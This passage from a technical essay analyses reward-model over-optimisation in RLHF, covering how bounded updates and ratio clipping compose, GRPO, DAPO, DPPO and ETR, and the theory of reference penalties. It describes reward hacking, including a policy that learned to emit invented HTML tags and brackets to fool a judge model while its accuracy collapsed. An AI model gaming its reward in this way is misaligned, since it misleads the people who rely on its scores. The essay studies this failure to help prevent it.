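Infinitely small updates follow the same path. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar, 2024) proves that running a natural-gradient flow on a fixed reward for time $t$ produces the policy that is optimal under a reference penalty of strength $1/t$. In the long run, the flow leaves only the highest-scoring responses, in proportion to their starting probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that natural-gradient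 steps of ordinary size also multiply a policy's probabilities by an exponential factor when the policy has a separate adjustable score for each action.

Zhu and colleagues show how a reward model can give its highest score to a bad response. In their example, the first of three responses has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, a reward model fitted fully to the data scores it infinitely higher than the first.

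Suppose the fit stops earlier, at scores of 1, 0 and 2, and the starting policy writes the three responses 49%, 49% and 2% of the time (these figures are invented). Average true reward rises from 0.49 to a peak of 0.71, at 0.37 nats from the starting policy, then declines towards zero as the policy shifts to writing only the third response. A tighter bound on each update would delay the decline but not prevent it.

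### Entropy floors, reference terms and real networks

An entropy floor does change the endpoint. In MORE it raises the old distribution to the power $\alpha = \eta/(\eta+\omega)$, which is below 1, so each update partly erases the ones before it. If both prices stay constant, $k$ updates give

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0^{\,\alpha^k}\exp\!\left(\big(1-\alpha^k\big)\frac{\hat r}{\omega}\right)$$

The total weight on the reward can no longer exceed $1/\omega$, so the policy stops short of the reward model's maximum. But the exponent on the starting policy shrinks to zero. In the limit, a language model would give equal probability to a fluent answer and a string of random tokens with the same score. Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid this by lowering the floor, so the search eventually narrows to a single point.

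*Leverage the Average* (2020), an analysis of relative-entropy penalties in reinforcement learning, describes the methods with and without an added entropy term as forms of averaging. The policy depends on the sum of all past reward estimates if there is no entropy term, and on a moving average that favours recent estimates if there is one.

Putting the reference policy into every update works better as a limit. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses an update that penalises divergence from the previous policy and from a fixed reference policy. Applied to a frozen score, with step size $s$ and reference penalty $\beta$, that update composes to

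$$\pi_k \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\big(1-(1-\beta s)^k\big)\frac{\hat r}{\beta}\right)$$

For small steps, the bracketed expression approaches 1, and the policy settles at the optimum it would reach with the reference penalty alone. The step size determines how quickly it gets there. In GRPO, too, it is the reference penalty that resists unlimited drift.

Real networks follow these formulas only roughly, because a language model's weights cannot represent every reweighting of its responses and training seldom solves an update exactly. Ackermann and colleagues compared a run under a constant reference penalty with one that periodically reset the reference policy, at settings for which the formula predicts the same result. The proxy rewards were similar, as predicted, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. Inexact updates can evidently produce a different policy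 from the one the formula predicts, and in that experiment the difference helped. The experiment does not show that inexact updates would keep a policy from drifting.

### Drift in the Gaussian example

The Gaussian search distribution shows how quickly small updates accumulate. Let it start at $N(0,1)$ with a frozen surrogate equal to $\theta$, so that each update moves the mean by $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ and leaves the spread alone. After $k$ updates the mean is $k\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, and

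$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_0) = \tfrac12\big(k\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\big)^2 = k^2\varepsilon$$

The relative entropies of $k$ individual updates, each equal to $\varepsilon$, add up to only $k\varepsilon$. Doubling the number of updates doubles that sum but quadruples the relative entropy between the final policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues measured similar quadratic growth in PPO runs.

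Now let the true reward be $\theta - \theta^2/10$. It agrees closely with the surrogate near zero, peaks at 5 and is back at zero by 10. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the mean moves by 0.2 per update:

| Updates | Gain in surrogate | Change in average true reward | Sum over updates (nats) | Total divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | +1.6 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | +2.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 50 |
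| 75 | 15 | −7.5 | 1.5 | 112.5 |

Over-optimisation begins after update 25, although no update exceeds its bound. Cutting the bound a hundredfold, to 0.0002 nats, makes each step ten times shorter. True reward then peaks at update 250 instead of update 25, but at the same mean and the same total divergence of 12.5 nats.

Refitting again removes the problem. At a mean of $\mu$, the refitted line has slope $1-\mu/5$, which is negative when $\mu$ is above 5, so the mean stays within about a step of the peak. When the mean is 0.2 from the peak, the average true reward is only 0.004 below its maximum.

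The refitted run also reaches 12.5 nats of total divergence, but all of that movement is beneficial. A reference bound of 2 nats would have stopped both runs at a mean of 2, after they had gained 1.6 of the available 2.5 points. In this example, total divergence becomes harmful only when the surrogate no longer reflects the true reward.

Refitting also helps with random errors, because the exponent in the composed policy becomes a sum of different estimates. *Leverage the Average* shows that the errors in these estimates can cancel if they are independent of each other.

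Language models recover from over-optimisation less easily than the Gaussian policy, which could return from a mean of 10 as soon as someone refitted its surrogate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which the reward model was retrained on new feedback between rounds of policy training. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, though the gains diminished. Restarting each round from the base policy was robust, but policies initialised in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

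### A rare exploit

A language model may already have a small chance of producing a pattern that the reward model overrates, such as a type of formatting, and training may simply make that pattern more common. A mean that moves steadily in one direction describes such failures poorly.

Suppose the starting policy uses such an exploit in one response per million. The reward model gives all exploit responses the same high score and all others the same lower score. At a constant price $\eta$, each update multiplies the odds of the exploit by the same factor, say $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. The odds after $k$ updates are then about $10^{-6}e^{0.1k}$, and they reach 1 when

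$$k = \frac{\ln 10^6}{0.1} \approx 138$$

For a small change in the log-odds, the relative entropy of an update is about $\tfrac12 p(1-p)(0.1)^2$, where $p$ is the exploit's current share of responses. This is largest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it equals 0.00125 nats. No update in the run exceeds about that amount, a sixteenth of the bound in the Gaussian example. All 138 updates together add up to about 0.025 nats. Measured directly from the start, however, the divergence is

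$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 6.2\ \text{nats}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with noisy checkers, decomposes total relative entropy into a term for the split between good and bad responses and terms for changes within each group. Here the updates never change the relative probabilities within a group, so those terms are zero and the 6.2 nats from the split are the whole divergence. In a real run, changes within the groups would add to that figure.

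The exploit is barely noticeable for most of this run. Its share of responses is about 0.1% after 69 updates and 1% after 92, then rises to 99% over the next 92. If the exploit started a thousand times rarer, at one response in a billion, it would reach 50% only 69 updates later, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the starting probability.

The run also changes more slowly than a 0.02-nat bound allows. An optimiser that used the whole bound every time could raise the exploit's probability from one in a million to about 0.3% in a single update, because even a huge proportional increase in a rare behaviour adds little relative entropy. The probability would pass 50% on the ninth update.

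### What holds for any policy

Between Gaussians there is at least a formula for the worst case. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, prove that two small steps of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ nats can produce a total of at most about

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2} = \big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}\big)^2$$

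The square roots of the divergences add, so two equal steps can give four times the divergence of one. This happens in the drift example, where divergence grows quadratically with the number of steps, which is close to the worst case while the total remains small.

For policies in general, bounding each update does not bound the total divergence from the original policy. Consider a 1,000-token response with a starting probability of $e^{-2012.5}$, or about 2 nats per token, which is ordinary for a long text. Raising its probability to one in 100,000 produces a divergence of only 0.02 nats, because the new policy still rarely produces this response. A second update that raises the probability to 0.4% also produces a divergence of 0.02 nats. The divergence from the original policy is then about 8 nats, and lower starting probabilities can make this total arbitrarily large.

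Total variation behaves better. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses, and it runs from 0 to 1. Unlike relative entropy, it obeys the triangle inequality. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, links the two measures:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_j,\pi_{j-1}) \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_k,\pi_0) \le k\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

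Bounding each update limits the loss of true reward over the first few updates. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new policies, however wrong the reward model is. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, one update can lower average true reward by at most 0.1, and three updates by at most 0.3. After ten updates the limit is 1, which gives no protection because it holds for any two policies.

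The guarantee is somewhat pessimistic, since the actual total variation in the Gaussian example is 0.68 after ten updates, though it reaches 0.99 by update 25. Keeping the guaranteed change below 0.1 over 1,000 updates would require each update to stay within 0.00000002 nats, one millionth of the bound used here.

Another way to limit total change is to measure it directly from a fixed model. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this for supervised fine-tuning in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*. They define their budget relative to the original model because local relative entropy measures changes in the weights on a scale that varies as the model moves. Equal budgets at different points in training need not move the model equally far from its starting point.

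### Time to measure and stop

Tighter update bounds give developers more time to notice a problem and stop. In the exploit example, suppose someone reads 100 responses after update 92 and another 100 after update 102, when the exploit's share is about 2.6%. They have a 97% chance of seeing at least one example across the two checks, while the exploit is still rare. With the faster optimiser, the exploit's share passes 50% on the ninth update, so someone who checked every ten updates would miss the entire rise.

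The reply depends on someone measuring true reward. Watching the proxy would not help, because it keeps rising throughout. Total divergence gives little warning either, since the exploit accounts for only 0.08 nats when it makes up 1% of responses. The people reading the responses must also recognise the exploit as bad, and they may not if it relies on a bias they share with the annotators.

Ackermann and colleagues observed the problem when they trained small language models on school mathematics with another language model as the judge. Without regularisation, the judge's score climbed sharply, while accuracy on test questions peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to produce excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which confused the judge. A larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The decline was easy to measure because the questions had known answers. For open-ended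 writing, someone would have had to judge the responses again.

Their experiments on general instructions did include a stopping rule, based on how often a stronger model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. With this rule as the only safeguard, the smallest policy ended at the 12.8% win rate it started with. The middle one rose from 20.6% to 21.7%, and the largest from 26.3% to 44.2%. Stopping in time avoided a loss, but the two smaller models improved little or not at all.

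The defender's reply would be stronger if there were a warning sign of over-optimisation that didn't require measuring true reward. Ackermann and colleagues found a possible one in the size of the policy's gradient, which rose as the policy began to get undeserved high scores from the judge. They caution that a reward model could also have a broad, flat maximum in the wrong place, where the gradient would stay small despite over-optimisation.

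Refitting the reward model on judgements of fresh responses takes far more data than using those judgements to decide when to stop. A few hundred responses can reveal a common exploit, whereas Ackermann and colleagues used at least 43,008 comparisons to train each of their reward models. Checking and stopping is therefore practical in many runs where full refitting is not, but it ends the run when the frozen reward model fails, while refitting would let the policy keep improving.

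## What update bounds do in current language-model training

Many recent training recipes have dropped the reference penalty and limit only the size of each update. Most of these recipes score answers with rules rather than a learned reward model. With a frozen reward model, dropping the penalty would be risky, because limiting each update slows over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it.

### Who has dropped the reference penalty

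*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an open-source system for training models to reason at length about mathematics. Its developers removed the relative-entropy penalty. They argued that RLHF is meant to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from the starting model, whereas a model that learns long reasoning moves far anyway. They also replaced the reward model with a rule, because policies tend to exploit reward models. An answer earns 1 if it matches the known solution and −1 otherwise. They rewrote the questions so that every answer is an integer, which makes marking errors unlikely.

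*UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing the penalty, and *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) omits it from training with binary rewards. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports omitting it because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. Its reward multiplies an accuracy score by a format score.

A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists six projects that trained without the relative-entropy penalty, including DAPO, and two that kept it and also reported substantial gains. One of the six, Skywork-OR1, tested training with and without the penalty. With it, the policy's divergence from the reference fell quickly towards zero, and its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, stopped improving.

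Developers are more cautious about removing the reference penalty where rewards are harder to check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) mixes reasoning, agent and general tasks in a single training stage. The first two use rule-based rewards, and the general tasks use a generative reward model that grades each answer against written criteria. The objective keeps the reference penalty but varies its strength by domain, and the paper says that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty, partly to limit overfitting to "spurious reward signals", and notes that arguments for removing it often concern models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents the penalty as typical of RLHF.

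The success of recipes like DAPO shows that a policy can move far from its starting point and keep improving when the reward is accurate, but it is weak evidence about training against a learned reward model.

### What ratio clipping limits

Without the reference penalty, the remaining limit in most of these recipes is the ratio clipping that GRPO inherited from PPO. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and let $\hat A$ be its estimated advantage. Each sampled token adds to the objective

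$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer end of the range. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain beyond a 20% increase. Lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage brings no further gain beyond a 20% decrease.

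Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio further outside the range, but it does not limit how far the ratio can move. Nothing pulls the ratio back once it has left the range, and updates for other tokens can push it further out because all tokens share the same weights. At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio is 1 apart from small numerical differences, so clipping has almost no effect. DAPO takes 16 gradient steps per batch, but some methods take only one, as *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* points out. In those methods, the learning rate is the main limit on how far the policy moves.

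Even when every ratio stays in range, the relative entropy of the update can be large. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, by Qi, Zhou and colleagues, illustrates the problem with two changes to a next-token probability:

| Change in probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Relative entropy (nats) | Clipped at ε = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.009 | Yes |
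| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 | No |

The relative entropies here average over the old policy and assume that the other tokens keep their relative shares. Clipping stops the change with the smaller relative entropy and permits one with about nineteen times as much. The same pattern holds when a token's probability rises. The DAPO paper gives an example in which a token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 before clipping applied, which is impossible, whereas a token with probability 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012.

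The mismatch arises because clipping depends on a single token. The total variation between two next-token distributions is half the average of $|\rho-1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO checks $|\rho-1|$ for only one sampled token, which is a very noisy estimate of that average.

For rare behaviours, clipping can be stricter than a relative-entropy bound. The earlier one-in-a-million exploit could pass 50% on the ninth update under a relative-entropy bound of 0.02 nats. If it depended on a single token and clipping held the probability ratio to exactly 1.2 at every update, it would take 72 updates. Clipping restrains longer exploits less, because it applies to each token separately. A 20-token phrase could become 38 times more probable in one update if the probability of every token in it rose by 20%.

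Experiments also suggest that clipping cannot always replace a penalty on divergence from the latest policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains small models from scratch, with a reward only at the end of each attempt. GRPO needed a relative-entropy penalty towards the policy that generated the batch, and without it GRPO collapsed despite clipping, with its error rising during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a guarantee for a clipped method, but the proof also requires relative-entropy regularisation towards the current policy.

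### Limiting divergence directly

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which replaces the test on the ratio with a test on the divergence. Each token's contribution becomes $M\rho\hat A$, where the mask $M$ is either 0 or 1:

$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat A>0,\ \rho>1 \text{ and } D>\delta \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat A<0,\ \rho<1 \text{ and } D>\delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

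$D$ is the divergence between the old and new next-token distributions at that position, and $\delta$ is the threshold. The mask blocks an update only if $D$ already exceeds $\delta$ and the update would move the token's probability further from its old value. Like clipping, it does not reverse a change that is already too large.

Calculating $D$ exactly would require storing probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position. The binary approximation treats the sampled token as one outcome and all other tokens as another. Total variation then reduces to the change in the sampled token's probability. The top-K approximation tracks the 20 most probable tokens, adds the sampled token if it is missing, and groups the rest. Both can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it. In one RLHF run, the 20 most probable tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9%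 after 100 steps, so the top-K version left out very little. The two approximations performed about equally well on mathematics, and most experiments used the simpler binary one.

The thresholds are loose. Most of the large runs that used total variation set $\delta = 0.2$, which would allow even the fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80. The relative-entropy version, with a threshold of 0.05 nats, would block it.

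DPPO also removes the protection that clipping gives against rare exploits. At a total-variation threshold of 0.2, the mask would allow a token's probability to rise from one in a million to about 20% in one update, and to pass 50% on the third. Actual gradient steps are usually much smaller, and training cannot reinforce a token until the policy samples it. Qi and colleagues deliberately loosened the limit on rare tokens because these tokens often matter for reasoning. When they removed clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, a small model learned mathematics much faster.

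### How small the bound would have to be

The theory behind DPPO is the language-model version of the TRPO theorem described earlier, with its penalty of $2\xi T(T-1)(D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max})^2$ for responses of up to $T$ tokens. Setting that penalty equal to the largest absolute reward, $\xi$, gives a largest shift in next-token probability of

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2T(T-1)}}$$

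For a 1,000-token response, this shift is about 0.0007. DPPO's thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2 are more than 200 times larger, and at 0.2 the penalty is about 80,000 times the largest reward. Some of the large runs allowed responses of 16,384 tokens, for which the shift would be about 0.00004.

The tighter version of the theorem, based on the average shift, has a penalty of $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the shifts over a response. The penalty reaches $\xi$, the largest reward, when the shifts add up to 0.25, which is an average of 0.00025 per token over 1,000 tokens. Most tokens may hardly move, so the average shift can be far below a threshold of 0.2, but the threshold does not guarantee this. The theorem is a reason to measure divergence rather than ratios, but it does not justify the thresholds, which rest on experiments.

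### Stability when the reward is accurate

In the first of those experiments, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable algorithm should eventually reach 100% accuracy on these problems. Two methods with no update bound collapsed, despite a learning rate of only about one millionth. DPPO came close to 100%.

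The collapses came from a mismatch between two pieces of software. Developers generate responses with one and train with the other, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. In the unbounded runs, this mismatch grew until performance collapsed. It also grew in a clipped method that measured its ratios from probabilities recalculated by the training software. DPPO collapsed too when the researchers changed it to use the recalculated probabilities. An update bound evidently has to be measured from the probabilities that produced the data.

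They then looked for the weakest limit that would prevent collapse, and found it was enough to block updates that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. These updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. When they raised the cutoff to 0.8, the collapse returned. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 use a related rule, which ignores a below-average response if the policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. They report that it stabilised some unstable runs.

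Preventing collapse does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation. A policy exploits a reward model largely by making overrated responses more common, and this can happen in a stable run because the minimal mask does not limit increases in the probability of rewarded tokens.

In five larger experiments on mathematics, DPPO learned faster than clipped GRPO and finished with better results. GRPO collapsed in one of them. Varying DPPO's threshold between 0.10 and 0.20 in total variation, or between 0.05 and 0.15 nats, made little difference.

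*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* describes a harsher test of how tight the constraint should be, in which a policy was trained for many steps on one batch of responses to 1,000 prompts. Performance rose quickly at first, but further updates caused large policy drift and a collapse in the variety of responses. Tightening the relative-entropy constraint lowered the best performance and did not prevent the degradation. The researchers then trained the original policy to imitate the over-trained one within a trust region. This gave comparable or better performance at a much smaller divergence, so much of the original movement had been unnecessary. These experiments also used mathematics problems, so they concern the effects of reusing data rather than errors in a learned reward.

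### Tests with a learned reward model

Qi and colleagues tested DPPO in RLHF using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on a different set of prompts. In both cases, DPPO raised the proxy reward faster than GRPO and to a higher final level.

For another Qwen run, they also measured performance on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model. At step 150, DPPO's proxy reward was 51.32 and GRPO's was 36.70. DPPO also did better on the benchmark, winning 80.9% of comparisons after adjustment for answer length, against 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% for the initial model.

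By step 450, DPPO's proxy reward had risen to 70.27, compared with 45.24 for GRPO. But later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval than the one from step 150. Qi and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, so they reported results from step 150. The 80.9% is therefore partly due to stopping early, at a point they chose using AlpacaEval scores rather than the update bound.

This is over-optimisation under an update bound, with the benchmark standing in for true reward. It does not show that DPPO over-optimises more than GRPO at the same proxy reward. DPPO scored higher at step 150 than GRPO did at step 450, so GRPO may have been at an earlier stage of a similar progression. AlpacaEval's judge is also a proxy, with its own errors.

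The comparison also does not show the effect of a tighter bound, because DPPO and GRPO differ in which tokens they restrict as well as in how strongly, and Qi and colleagues varied the threshold only on mathematics. A direct test would train the same policy against the same frozen reward model at several thresholds, continue each run past its peak, and compare true reward at equal proxy reward. If the idealised derivation holds, a tighter threshold would delay the peak without changing its height. A higher peak would mean that the bound does more than slow the run.

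*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides a cleaner test of whether clipping alone prevents over-optimisation. Wang, Liu and Blanchet trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and GRPO, without any reference penalty. The frozen proxy reward model agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. Averaged over five runs, PPO's gold reward peaked 1.20 points above its starting value, at a divergence of 27 nats per response, when its proxy reward had risen by 2.35. GRPO's gold reward peaked 1.27 points above its starting value, at 39 nats, when its proxy reward had risen by 2.80. The gap between proxy and gold rewards widened as the policies moved further from the start. Clipping did not keep either policy close to its starting point or stop it before the gold reward peaked.

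### An adaptive update bound

The best evidence that an update bound can reduce exploitation comes from *ETR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, Elastic Trust Regions, adjusts the clipping range to each response. Models trained on mathematics received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model drifted towards responses of more than 5,000 tokens without a proportionate gain in accuracy. Under ETR, responses settled at about 3,500 tokens. Average accuracy on AIME 2025 was 25.4% with ETR and 22.8% with GRPO. ETR also avoided GRPO's late decline on AIME 2024.

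ETR replaces the fixed range of 0.2 with

$$\varepsilon = 0.2 + 0.1\tanh(\hat A) + 0.1\times 4p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers among the responses to that prompt. The middle term widens the range for successes and narrows it for failures. The last term widens it for prompts that the policy solves about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to tighter limits on wrong answers, which are common on hard problems. Their formula does not quite support this explanation. They sampled eight responses per prompt. If one of the eight is correct, the range is about 0.34 for the correct answer and 0.21 for the wrong ones, both wider than GRPO's. The range for wrong answers falls below 0.2 only if at least six of the eight are correct. The difference in length was measured, but its cause is uncertain.

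ETR shows that the form of an update bound can affect what a policy learns as well as how quickly. The derivation that bounded updates all follow one path assumes the same penalty coefficient on divergence for every response in an update. ETR's limits vary by response, so its path can differ. Other changes to the update, such as the gradient regularisation that Ackermann and colleagues use, may have a similar effect.

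The result does not carry over easily to a faulty reward model. ETR's reward checked the answer and gave no direct credit for length, so the extra tokens were more a sign of inefficiency than of an error in the reward. Both runs also kept a small reference penalty (coefficient 0.001). With a learned reward model, an overrated response would have a high advantage, and ETR would therefore allow larger updates towards it. Zhang and colleagues did not test open-ended tasks such as dialogue, where developers usually need a learned reward.

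## The case for bounding divergence from a fixed reference policy

Even if each update is bounded, many updates together can move a policy any distance from its starting point. A bound on divergence from a fixed reference policy prevents this by limiting the policy's total movement from that reference, regardless of the number of updates.

Bounding divergence from a fixed reference policy keeps the trained policy near the reward model's training data, which typically came from the reference policy or a closely related one. If nobody will refit the reward model, the argument goes, the policy should stay where human judgements support the scores. Zhao adds that developers already know the reference policy's language is reasonable, so staying close also protects fluency.

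### The optimal policy under a reference penalty

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises proxy reward minus the reference penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

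Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that $\hat r(y)$ equals $\beta\ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

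$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the last divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The proof requires $Z$ to be finite, which it is whenever the scores are bounded above. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) notes that the problem with a hard limit on total divergence has a solution of the same form, with $\beta$ determined by the limit.

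The formula is easier to read as a comparison of two responses, which is how He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use it for image generators:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose an exploit is a million times rarer than an ordinary answer under the reference policy. For the two to be equally common under the optimal policy, the exploit's reward must be higher by $\beta\ln 10^6$, or about $13.8\beta$. That is 13.8 points of reward at $\beta=1$ and 1.4 at $\beta=0.1$. The rarer an exploit is under the reference policy, the more the reward model has to overrate it before it becomes common under the optimal policy.

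The penalty works even better with a pass-or-fail reward. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to responses that pass. The penalty preserves the relative probabilities of passing responses, whereas without it every policy that always passes is equally good, including one that repeats a single answer. Suppose 30% of the reference policy's responses pass, a tenth of those are exploits, and the checker never rejects a correct answer. As $\beta$ shrinks, correct responses rise from 27% towards 90%, and exploits from 3% towards 10%. In this idealised case true reward cannot fall, however weak the penalty. It can fall with a learned reward model, which can score an exploit above a good answer.

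### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. By the identity above, training on the penalised objective minimises the divergence from that posterior, so it is variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states.

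On this reading, $\beta$ determines how much weight the scores get relative to the prior. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of reference responses and scores one point more than the alternatives. At $\beta=0.5$, its odds are multiplied by 7.4 and its share rises to 7%. At $\beta=0.1$, its odds are multiplied by about 22,000 and its share rises above 99%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accordingly describes training with a strong penalty as a modest update. With no penalty, the prior has no weight and only the highest-scoring responses remain. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward model.

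They also use the Bayesian view to separate two kinds of failure. Developers can define the wrong target, or training can approximate the right target badly. Reward-model error belongs to the first kind, and Bayes' rule does nothing to correct it. Write $e(y)$ for the proxy error. Then

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{e(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

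and the second factor is false evidence. Korbak and colleagues took the reward model as given, and acknowledged that policies can exploit its mistakes. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the true reward lost by optimising the proxy depends on this factor, so a weaker penalty can amplify the same error exponentially.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) turns the informal argument for staying close into a theorem. It compares the optimum for the proxy with the optimum for the true reward, judging both by true reward minus the reference penalty. In the notation used here,

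$$\text{loss} \le \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(e)$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of responses used to query the true reward. $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy trained on the proxy, the ideal policy or any policy between them makes a response more common than it is under $\rho$. The loss is small if the reward model's errors vary little on those responses and the policies do not stray far from them.

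Here, though, "far" refers to the largest ratio between probabilities, whereas relative entropy averages the logarithms of the ratios. In the earlier example, the exploit went from one response in a million to half of all responses, a 500,000-fold increase, with a relative entropy of 6.2 nats.

The penalty can also be seen as insurance against errors in the reward model. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that a penalised policy is protected against an adversary who lowers the reward of each response by $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy that raises a behaviour from 1% to 50% of responses is protected against an overestimate of 0.39 points. For an exploit that rises from one in a million to 50%, the figure is 1.31 points. Greater protection for rarer responses makes sense if the reward model is less accurate about them. But for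 a given $\beta$, the amount of protection depends only on the probabilities, not on any measurement of the reward model's errors.

### How far the proxy gap can grow

Two standard inequalities limit how much the proxy gap can grow as the policy diverges from the reference policy. Let $D$ be the total divergence in nats per response, averaged over prompts.

Suppose first that proxy error always lies in an interval of width $M$. Its average can then change by at most $M$ times the total variation between the two policies, and Pinsker's inequality gives

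$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})| \le M\sqrt{D/2}$$

Wahi derives this bound and observes that it does not require error to increase with distance. But it does require a known $M$. Mroueh notes that reward models usually output an unbounded number, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues add that the error can grow without limit even when the Bradley–Terry loss is perfectly minimised.

The other inequality replaces the range of the error with a condition on its tails under the reference policy. Let $f$ be the proxy error minus its average under that policy. The error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if

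$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(\lambda f)\big] \le \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2} \quad\text{for every } \lambda$$

This means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. For normally distributed error, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

The proof reuses Dymetman's identity. Put $f$ in place of the reward and $1/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The divergence from the optimum cannot be negative, so dropping it gives the Donsker–Varadhan inequality:

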